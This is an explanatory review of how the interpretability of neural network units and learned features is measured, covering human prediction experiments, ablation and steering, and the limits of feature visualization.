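# Measuring how readable neural network features are, and whether the ratings track what the features do

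## What does it mean to call a network feature interpretable?

Interpretability research studies what information the numbers inside a trained neural network carry and how the network turns them into an output. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using learned weights, and outputs a new list. An image classifier begins with pixel values and ends with a score for each class of object. A language model begins with text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ends with a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to improve the final output, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers in between will represent.

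Researchers call a network feature interpretable when a person can put into words what it does. To make this judgement less subjective, they have devised legibility scores, which measure how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, can describe a feature or predict when its value will be large. But "what it does" can mean either what activates the feature or what the feature causes later in the network, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the other.

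### Units, directions and learned features

The smallest thing to inspect is a neuron, which is one number in the list that a layer outputs. Its value on a given input is its activation, and a neuron "fires" when that value is high. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small filter at every position in the image, so each filter produces a map of values, called a channel. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes the usual practice of treating each output channel as a separate item. A *unit* is either one neuron or one output channel averaged over the image.

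A *direction* is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If the neurons have activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ and the weights are w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the direction's activation is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ. A single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. A layer has a fixed number of neurons but infinitely many directions, so a concept could have its own direction even if no single neuron is dedicated to it.

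Researchers began to look beyond neurons because many seemed to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Cammarata helped establish that view but now rejects it for the classic examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses which look unrelated may share a regularity that becomes clear only with a better understanding of the computation they support.

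If a network does mix concepts together, a second model might be able to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the activations h of one layer and computes from them a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then multiplies each non-zero entry by its own direction and adds the results to approximate the original activations: h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Training adjusts both the directions and the rule for computing z so that the approximation is close while few entries are non-zero. The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the *learned features*, and zⱼ is the activation of feature j. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used SAEs with about 65,000 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Training optimizes for accuracy and sparsity, not readability, so experiments are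 needed to find out whether learned features are easier to read than neurons.

### What makes a unit fire, and what follows when it does

Let x be an input, a(x) the activation of some unit or direction on that input, and r(x) everything else that the later layers receive. The network's output is then

y = g(a(x), r(x)),

where g stands for the rest of the network. An *activation description* is a statement of which inputs make the unit active, and it concerns the arrow from x to a. A *causal description* is a statement of what changes in the later computation or the output when the unit changes, and it concerns the arrow from a to y.

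Most of the familiar evidence concerns how the input x affects a unit's activation a. Researchers typically collect natural exemplars, the real images or texts from a dataset that activate the unit most strongly. For image networks, they also produce feature visualizations, synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as strongly as possible. *What is Missing?* (2026) treats a network as a structural causal model, a system of equations in which one can set a variable and trace the effects. In those terms, a feature visualization is an intervention on the input, since it sets x to an artificial image and records the unit's activation. It does not examine what later layers do with that activation.

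A unit's activation description can be perfect while its causal description is false. Suppose a language model contains a unit that fires on every mention of a colour and on nothing else. Anyone who reads ten of its exemplars can predict the eleventh, so it gets the highest possible legibility score. When the model is asked what colour a ripe lemon is, the unit fires and the model answers "yellow". With the unit switched off, the model still answers "yellow", because another part of the network stores facts about fruit and supplies the colour. On this question g(a, r) and g(0, r) give the same answer, so the causal description "this unit supplies the colour" is false. Passive observation would not have exposed the mistake, because the input drives both a and r, and the unit's activation and the colour word in the answer therefore appear together whether or not one depends on the other.

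Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a real case much like this one. They asked a language model for the colour of grass and found two learned features that both fired on "green", had similar top examples, and directly promoted similar green-related words in the output. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the prompt asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. An intervention that has no effect on one prompt therefore doesn't show what the feature does on others.

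The same researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature altered the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by likely effect. On a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random ordering would average 0.5, the top activating examples alone gave a score of 0.457, only slightly better than chance. Information about which later features each candidate feeds improved the score to 0.381. The work is preliminary, and it tests a hard case because the features in each group were chosen for their resemblance.

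Sometimes a description of what activates a feature and a description of its effect on the output differ, though both are correct. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and that promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The feature helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", so either description alone would be misleading. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a feature that makes the model output words associated with reputation, but the inputs that activate it follow no pattern that is easy to state.

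Whether a unit counts as polysemantic can depend on whether it is judged by its inputs or by its contribution to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. The automated description of when it activates does not mention "John".

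*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes a concept that a neuron *encodes* from one that the network *uses*. Checking whether a neuron activates on the texts that its description picks out can show only that it encodes the concept. Showing that the network uses the concept requires intervening on the neuron.

A claim of intermediate strength concerns which part of the input causes the activation. Suppose the images that most strongly activate a unit all show dogs on lawns. "Fires on pictures of dogs on lawns" is correct, but the unit might be responding only to the dog's head, or only to the grass. Researchers can test this by covering one patch of the image and measuring how a(x) changes. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a human experiment based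 on this idea, in which participants judged which of two square patches would change a unit's activation more. Such a claim is fully causal, but it concerns only the arrow from x to a, so it doesn't establish what depends on the unit.

### Ablation and steering

To test a causal description, researchers change the feature's activation *a* directly, leave the rest of the layer unchanged, and compare the outputs. There are two common ways to do this.

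*Ablation* switches a unit off, or fixes it at a constant value, to see how this affects the network. A learned feature exists only in the SAE's reconstruction of a layer, so Hoang and colleagues rebuild the layer's activations twice, once with all the active features and once with a single feature set to zero, and run both versions through the remaining layers. They compare these two runs with each other rather than comparing the ablated run with the original network, because that difference would include the SAE's approximation error as well as the effect of the missing feature.

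*Steering* means adding a direction to the network's activations, or holding a feature at a high value, to see how the output changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give a model an open-ended prompt such as "I think" and amplify one feature while the model continues the text. They then ask a second language model, which is given only the feature's description, to tell the resulting texts from two other sets made by amplifying random features. Weak steering has no visible effect and strong steering wrecks the text, so they use several strengths, calibrated by how far each shifts the model's next-token predictions.

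Ablation and steering can give different results for the same unit because they test different things. Ablation shows whether the network needs the unit on a given input, and steering shows whether the unit can push the output by itself. The network doesn't need the invented colour unit to answer a question about lemons, but forcing the unit to a high value might still fill the model's prose with colour words. The same intervention can also have different effects in different contexts. When Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts, the effects on the output rarely lined up along a common direction. A causal description of a feature may therefore need to specify the circumstances as well as the effect.

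If ablating a unit has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because the unit may contribute nothing or other units may contribute the same thing. Both tests can also push a network into states that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple version of this for patching, a related technique that copies part of the network's activity from one input into its processing of another. In the example, the natural activations of two neurons all lie within a circle of radius r. Patching combines the first neuron's value from a state at the right-hand edge of the circle with the second neuron's value from a state at the top. Each value occurs naturally, but the combined state is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than any natural state. The disturbance can be much cruder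 in practice, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

Moving activations outside their natural range does no harm if the deviation does not affect later layers. For example, if the activations are h + v, where h is the natural part and v the unnatural part, and the next layer's weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the computation is unchanged. A deviation is dangerous when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. The output may then change exactly as the researcher predicted, but for a reason that plays no part in the network's ordinary operation. Grant and colleagues found measurable divergence in all three of the common methods they examined, including simply replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. They add that divergence alone does not invalidate a result, since the harm depends on what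 the researcher wants to claim. An intervention gives the most direct evidence about the arrow from a to y, but only for the network in the state the intervention created.

### Why researchers asked for measurements

For years, the evidence that a unit was interpretable was mostly pictures. An article would show the images that activated the unit most strongly, or a synthetic image, and readers would conclude from these that the unit detected dogs, for example. In the standard critique of this practice, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that inspection by eye encourages researchers to pick examples that overstate a property, whether or not they mean to, and that it can work as a Rorschach test, confirming what they already believed. A vivid image also makes people feel they understand the unit, whether or not it represents the unit accurately.

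One of their illustrations, borrowed from Ferenc Huszár, concerns a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A method that searches for the neuron's single optimal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static the neuron responds to most. Their other main case is saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which pixels supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps had looked convincing because they traced edges, and people find edges meaningful. The researchers could discover this only by comparing maps from a trained network with maps from one that had learned nothing.

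Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable hypotheses, quantitative measurements, baselines, and controlled tests on people for any method meant to inform people. They illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in stages. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but finding some proves little without knowing how many would turn up by chance. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity, and tests this against the rival prediction that removing a curve direction spread across many neurons does more damage. These revisions move the hypothesis from the arrow between x and a to the arrow between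 a and y.

Removing a neuron from a trained network shows how that network performs without a part that was present throughout training. Single-unit ablation cannot show whether the network had to learn such a neuron in the first place.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic work now comes closer to this standard, with hypotheses that range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. A claim that could be used to debug a network would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. Activation descriptions were the first to have clear criteria. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel cite Leavitt and Morcos as a reason for scoring units by whether people can predict which images activate them, and automated ratings later used language models for the same kind of task. These scores measure how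 well a participant predicts a(x), and they don't depend on how the network uses that activation.

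## Do synthetic images help people predict a unit better than real ones?

Human experiments on the units of image networks began as a test of feature visualization, which generates synthetic images to show what a unit responds to. Two experiments compared these images directly with real photographs. In one, people predicted a unit's activations worse from the synthetic images, and in the other they did about equally well with both. Critics have since questioned whether the synthetic images reflect how a network normally operates at all. Newer visualization methods produce better images, but the human tests of these methods did not include photographs.

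### Making an image that activates a unit

A unit's activation a(x) depends on the pixels of the image x, and one can compute how much it would rise if any given pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change together form the gradient, ∇a(x). To make a feature visualization, researchers start from random noise and repeatedly move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

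x ← x + η∇a(x),

where η sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient ascent. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation, but there the images stay fixed and the weights change. The standard version of the technique comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. Most of its images maximise a whole channel, though the same procedure can target a single neuron, an entire layer or the score for one class of object.

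Gradient ascent alone produces an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they trace part of the noise to the operations that shrink a layer's maps, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which are penalties or restrictions that push the search towards images with a more natural structure. In the simplest case, the search maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

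Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which removes the noise but also weakens genuine edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes are strengthened. Another method searches only among the outputs of a second network that has learned to generate realistic images. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

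With little regularisation, a synthetic image contains mostly what activates the unit, but it looks nothing like the network's normal inputs. Stronger regularisation makes the image more realistic, but may also add things that merely accompany what activates the unit. Olah and colleagues place dataset images further along this range than even the strongest regularisers.

The case for synthetic images is that optimisation separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that only correlate with them. If a unit's strongest exemplars are photographs of animal faces, the unit could be detecting whole faces or only snouts, since one rarely appears without the other. If a snout alone raises the activation, gradient ascent need not add the rest of the face. In its captions, *Feature Visualization* questions what three real units detect: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, and clouds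 or fluffiness.

Olah and colleagues also warn that a single synthetic image can mislead. One unit's visualization showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images together and added a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to the texture of fur. They checked this against photographs from the dataset, which broadly confirmed it and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

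### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much people learn from these pictures. They used InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues had studied, and treated each channel as a unit. For every unit they ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by the activation they caused. A trial then went as follows:

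1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Depending on the condition, the references are all synthetic or all photographs, or there are none.
2. Two new photographs appear in the centre of the screen, one from near the top of the ranking and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.
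4. The screen shows the correct answer.

This is a two-alternative forced choice, so a participant who guesses should be right half the time. In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks were tested on 45 units from across the network. They chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without references they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often reported high confidence. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline, and the result surprised them.

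Raw percentages understate the difference, because guessing already earns 50%. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2,

which rearranges to k = 2p − 1. For synthetic images k = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, and for photographs k = 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84. On this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. They also made more than twice as many errors with synthetic images, 18% against 8%.

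A second experiment with 23 people, ten of them experts, covered 80 units and varied how many reference images participants saw. Participants predicted better with photographs than with synthetic images in all four arrangements, including when they saw only one strongly activating image. In that arrangement, accuracy with a synthetic image was 65% according to the abstract and 64% according to the results section.

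| Participants | References | Synthetic, correct | Natural, correct | Synthetic, k | Natural, k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nine strong, nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 23 | nine strong, nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 23 | one strong | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

With the full set of references, the accuracy gap between photographs and synthetic images grew from 10 points in the first experiment to 19 in the second, because accuracy with synthetic images fell while accuracy with photographs hardly changed.

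People who had never worked with neural networks did about as well as people who had (the difference was not significant, p = 0.44), which later allowed researchers to recruit participants online. Borowski and colleagues also compared randomly chosen units with units hand-picked because they looked interpretable. They found no significant difference with synthetic references (p = 0.18) or natural ones (p = 0.59), but this comparison involved only ten people and nine hand-picked units. A test that combined both kinds of reference found a small advantage for the hand-picked units (p = 0.035). Hand-picking therefore probably had only a small effect on these scores.

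Borowski and colleagues argue that participants should be tested on photographs because people want to know how units behave on natural inputs, though this might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimisation early, at the activation level of the photographs, the images hardly resembled meaningful features, so there was no easy way to match the two kinds of image for activation strength.

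A more serious problem with the 50% baseline is that participants can beat it by elimination, without using the strongly activating references. Some reported that when one photograph clearly resembled the weakly activating references, they chose the other. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this shortcut on two other networks. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6% on units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

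If the true baseline is b, the corrected score becomes (p − b)/(1 − b). The control did not cover InceptionV1, but a baseline of 60% there would lower the corrected scores in the first experiment from 0.64 to 0.55 for synthetic images and from 0.84 to 0.80 for photographs. The no-reference condition could not have revealed the shortcut, because it removed the weakly activating images along with the strong ones. Elimination does not explain all of the advantage of photographs, because participants who saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones still did better with a photograph.

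Results varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For one unit, only four of ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references, while nine of ten did with photographs. For another unit, the pattern was reversed. The easy units seemed to respond to clear object parts or shapes, while the hard ones often had varied references with no obvious common element. Borowski and colleagues report that they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and could not tell how. A high score on this task therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could describe the unit's behaviour.

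The task also doesn't require much precision. If a unit's strongest exemplars all show dogs on lawns, someone who thinks it detects dogs and someone who thinks it detects grass will both correctly choose a new photograph of a dog on a lawn over one of a kitchen. Distinguishing what activates the unit from what appears alongside it doesn't improve a person's score, yet helping people make that distinction was the supposed strength of synthetic images.

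### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann and colleagues say that comments on the first study, including some by Olah, prompted a second one, the occlusion experiment mentioned earlier. They took a photograph that strongly activates the unit and covered part of it with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. Out of all possible positions for the square, they kept the one that left the activation highest and the one that left it lowest. Participants saw both versions of the photograph and had to choose the one that activates the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit detects snouts should choose the version in which the snout is still visible.

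The experiment again used InceptionV1 and had five conditions:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine photographs;
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images;
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch;
- no references at all.

The study had 323 crowd workers, each in only one condition. The researchers analysed data from 50 workers per condition who had passed attention and effort checks. The two lead researchers also completed every condition to estimate the best a person could do.

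Without references, the crowd workers were right in 60 ± 3% of trials. They were right in 68 ± 4% (abstract) or 67 ± 4% (results section) with synthetic images, and in 66% or 67% with the other three kinds of reference. Only the no-reference condition differed significantly from the rest. After the same correction for guessing as before, participants knew the answer in about 20% of trials without references and about 34% with them. The two experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

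People can beat chance without references because the photograph itself contains hints. To see how far such hints go, Zimmermann and colleagues scored several strategies that use no information about the unit:

- choose the version whose square is farther from the centre, since photographers tend to put important things in the middle;
- choose the version that leaves the main object more visible;
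- choose the version whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky;
- choose the version whose square covers the area that people are less likely to look at, as estimated by a model of human gaze.

The main-object and uniform-area strategies each reached about 63%. Even with nine reference images, people scored only about four points higher than someone who knew nothing about the unit and assumed it responded to the most prominent object.

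The kinds of reference may still differ in quality, since the margins of 3 to 5 points leave room for a modest difference in either direction. For most units, accuracy was near chance or only a little above it, so one kind of image had little room to outperform another. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of the relevant feature, or several features at once. People did better when the two versions differed more in activation, so part of the difficulty came from the choice of images. Still, synthetic images showed no clear advantage over photographs, even though this task should have suited them better than the first one did.

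The researchers altered the image and never the unit, so the experiment tested what causes the activation and not what the activation causes.

### Visualizations and the network's normal operation

People might score low because they have trouble reading accurate synthetic images, or because the images are unreliable. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that the images can be unreliable. They first built networks in which a unit's visualization is unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

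One of their constructions, a "fooling circuit", gives the classifier a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. It combines an existing feather unit F, an existing donut unit D, and a small added classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. In simplified form, the circuit computes

B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),
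A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E = 1, so the large negative term forces B to zero and A = F. During feature visualization, E = 0, so C is zero and A = D. Gradient ascent on A therefore draws a donut. The added classifier has an easy job, since an image that begins as noise and ends as a feature visualization never looks much like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues installed such circuits throughout the last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit they could make the visualizations show any pattern they liked, including the Mona Lisa.

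The other construction needs no classifier. It relies on synthetic images activating units far more strongly than photographs do, as Borowski and colleagues had noticed. Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay at zero for every natural image and switch on only at higher activations. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both constructions require someone to tamper with the network, which the researchers consider rare. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, should not rely on feature visualizations of a network someone else trained.

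For ordinary networks, the researchers proposed a different check. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer and rescaled the similarity so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes. Through about the first two thirds of InceptionV1, the similarity was close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat were about as dissimilar to those for photographs of cats as to those for photographs of pizzas. The similarity rose in the last third.

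Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, but their measurement better supports a weaker claim. Photographs of one class often share backgrounds and lighting as well as the object, and a synthetic image that isolates the object should lack that shared background and lighting. Some of the missing similarity may therefore be what Olah and colleagues wanted to remove. This explanation is less convincing in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects, because a good picture of a cat should activate the units for a cat's parts. The check also covered only last-layer units, each of which corresponds to a known class.

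In the final part of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues analyze mathematically how well someone could use a perfect visualization method to predict a function's value f(x) for a new input x. Such a method would show the inputs at which f is largest and smallest, and its values there. One can always guess the midpoint between those two values, and the error is then at most half the distance between them. They prove that for many kinds of function, including trained neural networks, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error.

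A one-dimensional example shows why. Take two functions that never decrease and that both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. One reaches 0.99 almost immediately and then rises slowly to 1. The other stays near 0 until just before x = 1 and then rises steeply. At x = 0.5, the first is close to 1 and the second is close to 0, so someone who knows only the minimum and maximum can't tell whether f(0.5) is closer to 0 or 1. Predictions become reliable only for very restricted functions, such as straight lines with a single input, or when we know that the function changes very slowly.

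These theorems rule out a guarantee for every possible network, but they still allow useful predictions about particular ones. Borowski's participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, well above chance, because they brought their own expectations about which images resemble each other. Natural exemplars have the same theoretical limit, since a handful of photographs does not determine how an arbitrary function behaves on all others. In practice, photographs have the advantage of coming from the same distribution as the images whose effect on the unit people want to predict.

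Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with dataset images. They add that even this may fail, because others have shown that someone with access to a network can manipulate its natural exemplars too. In the earlier occlusion experiment, people did no better with a mixture of synthetic images and photographs than with either kind alone.

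### Better visualizations and newer human tests

One possible reply to these results is that they concern an old method. Olah's technique dates from 2017 and produces especially noisy images for larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a replacement called MACO. An image can be broken down into waves, from broad gradations to fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude r at its average over natural images and adjusts only the phases φ:

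x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the operation that turns the waves back into an image. Because the magnitudes cannot change, fine noise cannot build up.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO with the occlusion task on 174 people and three networks, including a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than people who saw Olah's images, which gave no significant improvement over no visualization. The units came from the output layer, so each stood for a class of object, and a recognisable picture of that object would be enough to solve many trials. The experiment shows that MACO improved on the older method, but it had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues had found. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) suggests a parallel study with directions in place of single neurons.

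Fel and colleagues acknowledge the finding that dataset examples help people more than synthetic ones. They attribute it to synthetic images looking unrealistic and often being used in isolation. They also concede that a realistic image may not explain a network well, and that an informative one may have to depart from the statistics of natural images, for example to expose a misleading cue the network has learned. Olah and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2017. A visualization that looks more like a photograph is easier to read, but it may be less able to isolate what causes a unit to respond.

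*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moved further towards realism. The method takes real images, or patches of them, that activate the unit, and records how activations are distributed within each channel of selected earlier layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image to produce similar distributions, rather than to maximise the unit's activation. For units inside the network, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the target unit, so that grass in the background of many bird photographs doesn't end up in the image for a beak detector.

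In one study, 58 volunteers rated VITAL's images higher than those of competing methods. In one task, they rated how well each visualization matched photographs that strongly activate the unit. This task favours VITAL, which builds its images to resemble such photographs in the network's internal activations, and it does not measure whether people can predict how strongly the unit will respond to an image.

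Görgün and colleagues therefore also ran a version of the occlusion task with 42 people. For nine units inside ResNet-50, participants were right in 95.2% of trials with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with an older method of the kind Olah introduced. If each participant answered one question per unit, and the questions were divided evenly among the methods, those are 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, a difference of eight between VITAL and MACO. Even with the oldest method, participants scored about 20 percentage points higher than people had with synthetic images in the original occlusion experiment, which suggests that these trials were easier. The experiment had no condition without reference images, which would have shown how often people could guess correctly, and none with photographs.

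More recent human studies mostly no longer compare synthetic images with real ones. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether individual neurons and learned features were interpretable, answering yes, maybe or no. Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study of learned features in six vision transformers. They dropped the forced choice because of the elimination shortcut, and showed every participant a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature fires in each one. Some participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire, and others described the feature in their own words.

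The clicking task yields a score between 0 and 1. A heatmap assigns a value to every pixel of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a value no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p/m if p is below m, and
s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

If the average value lies at the 70th percentile, so that m = 0.7, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. A click on a spot of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But someone who clicked at random would average about 0.40 in this example, because more than half the pixels lie below the mean. The median scores of the six models ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, so people could usually point to roughly the right place. Like the occlusion task, this task measures which part of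 an input activates a feature.

For the written descriptions, the researchers used a separate model that compares text with images to measure how closely each description matched the regions where the feature fires. They also measured how much participants' descriptions agreed. Across the 377 participants in the two tasks, models whose features people could locate also tended to have features that people could describe. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they did either task. They felt most confident when describing features of DINOv2, a model that learned from images without labels, but its features had the lowest location score of the six models and the lowest agreement between descriptions.

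## Do larger or more accurate models have more readable units?

InceptionV1, the network in the first human experiments, dates from 2014 and has 6.8 million parameters, the weights adjusted during training. Networks have since become far larger, and there are two reasons to expect larger ones to be more readable. First, networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. If that is because they rely on the same features as people, those features should be easier to recognise. Second, according to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more units has less need to represent several concepts with the same unit, so each unit could have a clearer meaning.

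In human experiments on nine image networks, neither size nor accuracy made units easier to read. In a later, automated version of the same test on hundreds of networks, the more accurate networks tended to have slightly less readable units. None of these networks were designed to be readable, and more recent work suggests that changes in architecture may matter more than size.

### Nine image networks

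Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel chose their nine networks to allow four kinds of comparison:

- size, from InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet) to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters;
- architecture, including wider networks, deeper networks and a vision transformer;
- training data, with ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B each in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and one that first learned from 400 million images;
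- robustness, with an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained to withstand tiny changes to an image that are designed to fool a network.

Participants did the same forced-choice task as in Borowski's experiments. The researchers chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because a simple random draw would have favoured later layers, where convolutional networks have most of their units. They selected 84 units per network and wanted 30 people to judge each one. At 40 trials per person, this took 84 × 30/40 = 63 people for each network and type of reference image. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

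With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and ViT, than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and was unrelated to how well people could read their units. Networks whose decisions were more like people's did not have more readable units either, which counts against the first reason for optimism.

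With synthetic references, scores were lower for every network and appeared to decline as the network's accuracy rose. Part of that decline may come from feature visualization, the method used to make the images, which researchers had developed mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted two important settings for each unit but could not revisit every choice in the method. They left transformers out of this condition because they found no sound way to make coherent images for those models. With synthetic images, the robust ResNet-50 did much better than the ordinary one and significantly better than every other network except InceptionV1, but photographs that activated its units still helped people far more.

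The study could have missed small differences. In a pilot, two of the networks differed by 10 percentage points, which the researchers decided would matter in practice, so they chose the number of units needed to detect a gap of that size reliably. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from scale than against a gain of two or three points.

Comparisons between networks also depend on how often people can succeed by elimination. In the study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted the baselines from their elimination control and concluded that the transformer was actually the more readable. But a network with a higher baseline also has less room above it. The earlier correction, (p − b)/(1 − b), allows for this and gives

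(0.83 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.575 for ResNet-50, and
(0.80 − 0.536)/0.464 = 0.569 for ViT-B/32.

On this measure the two networks are practically equal, which agrees with the original finding that architecture made little difference.

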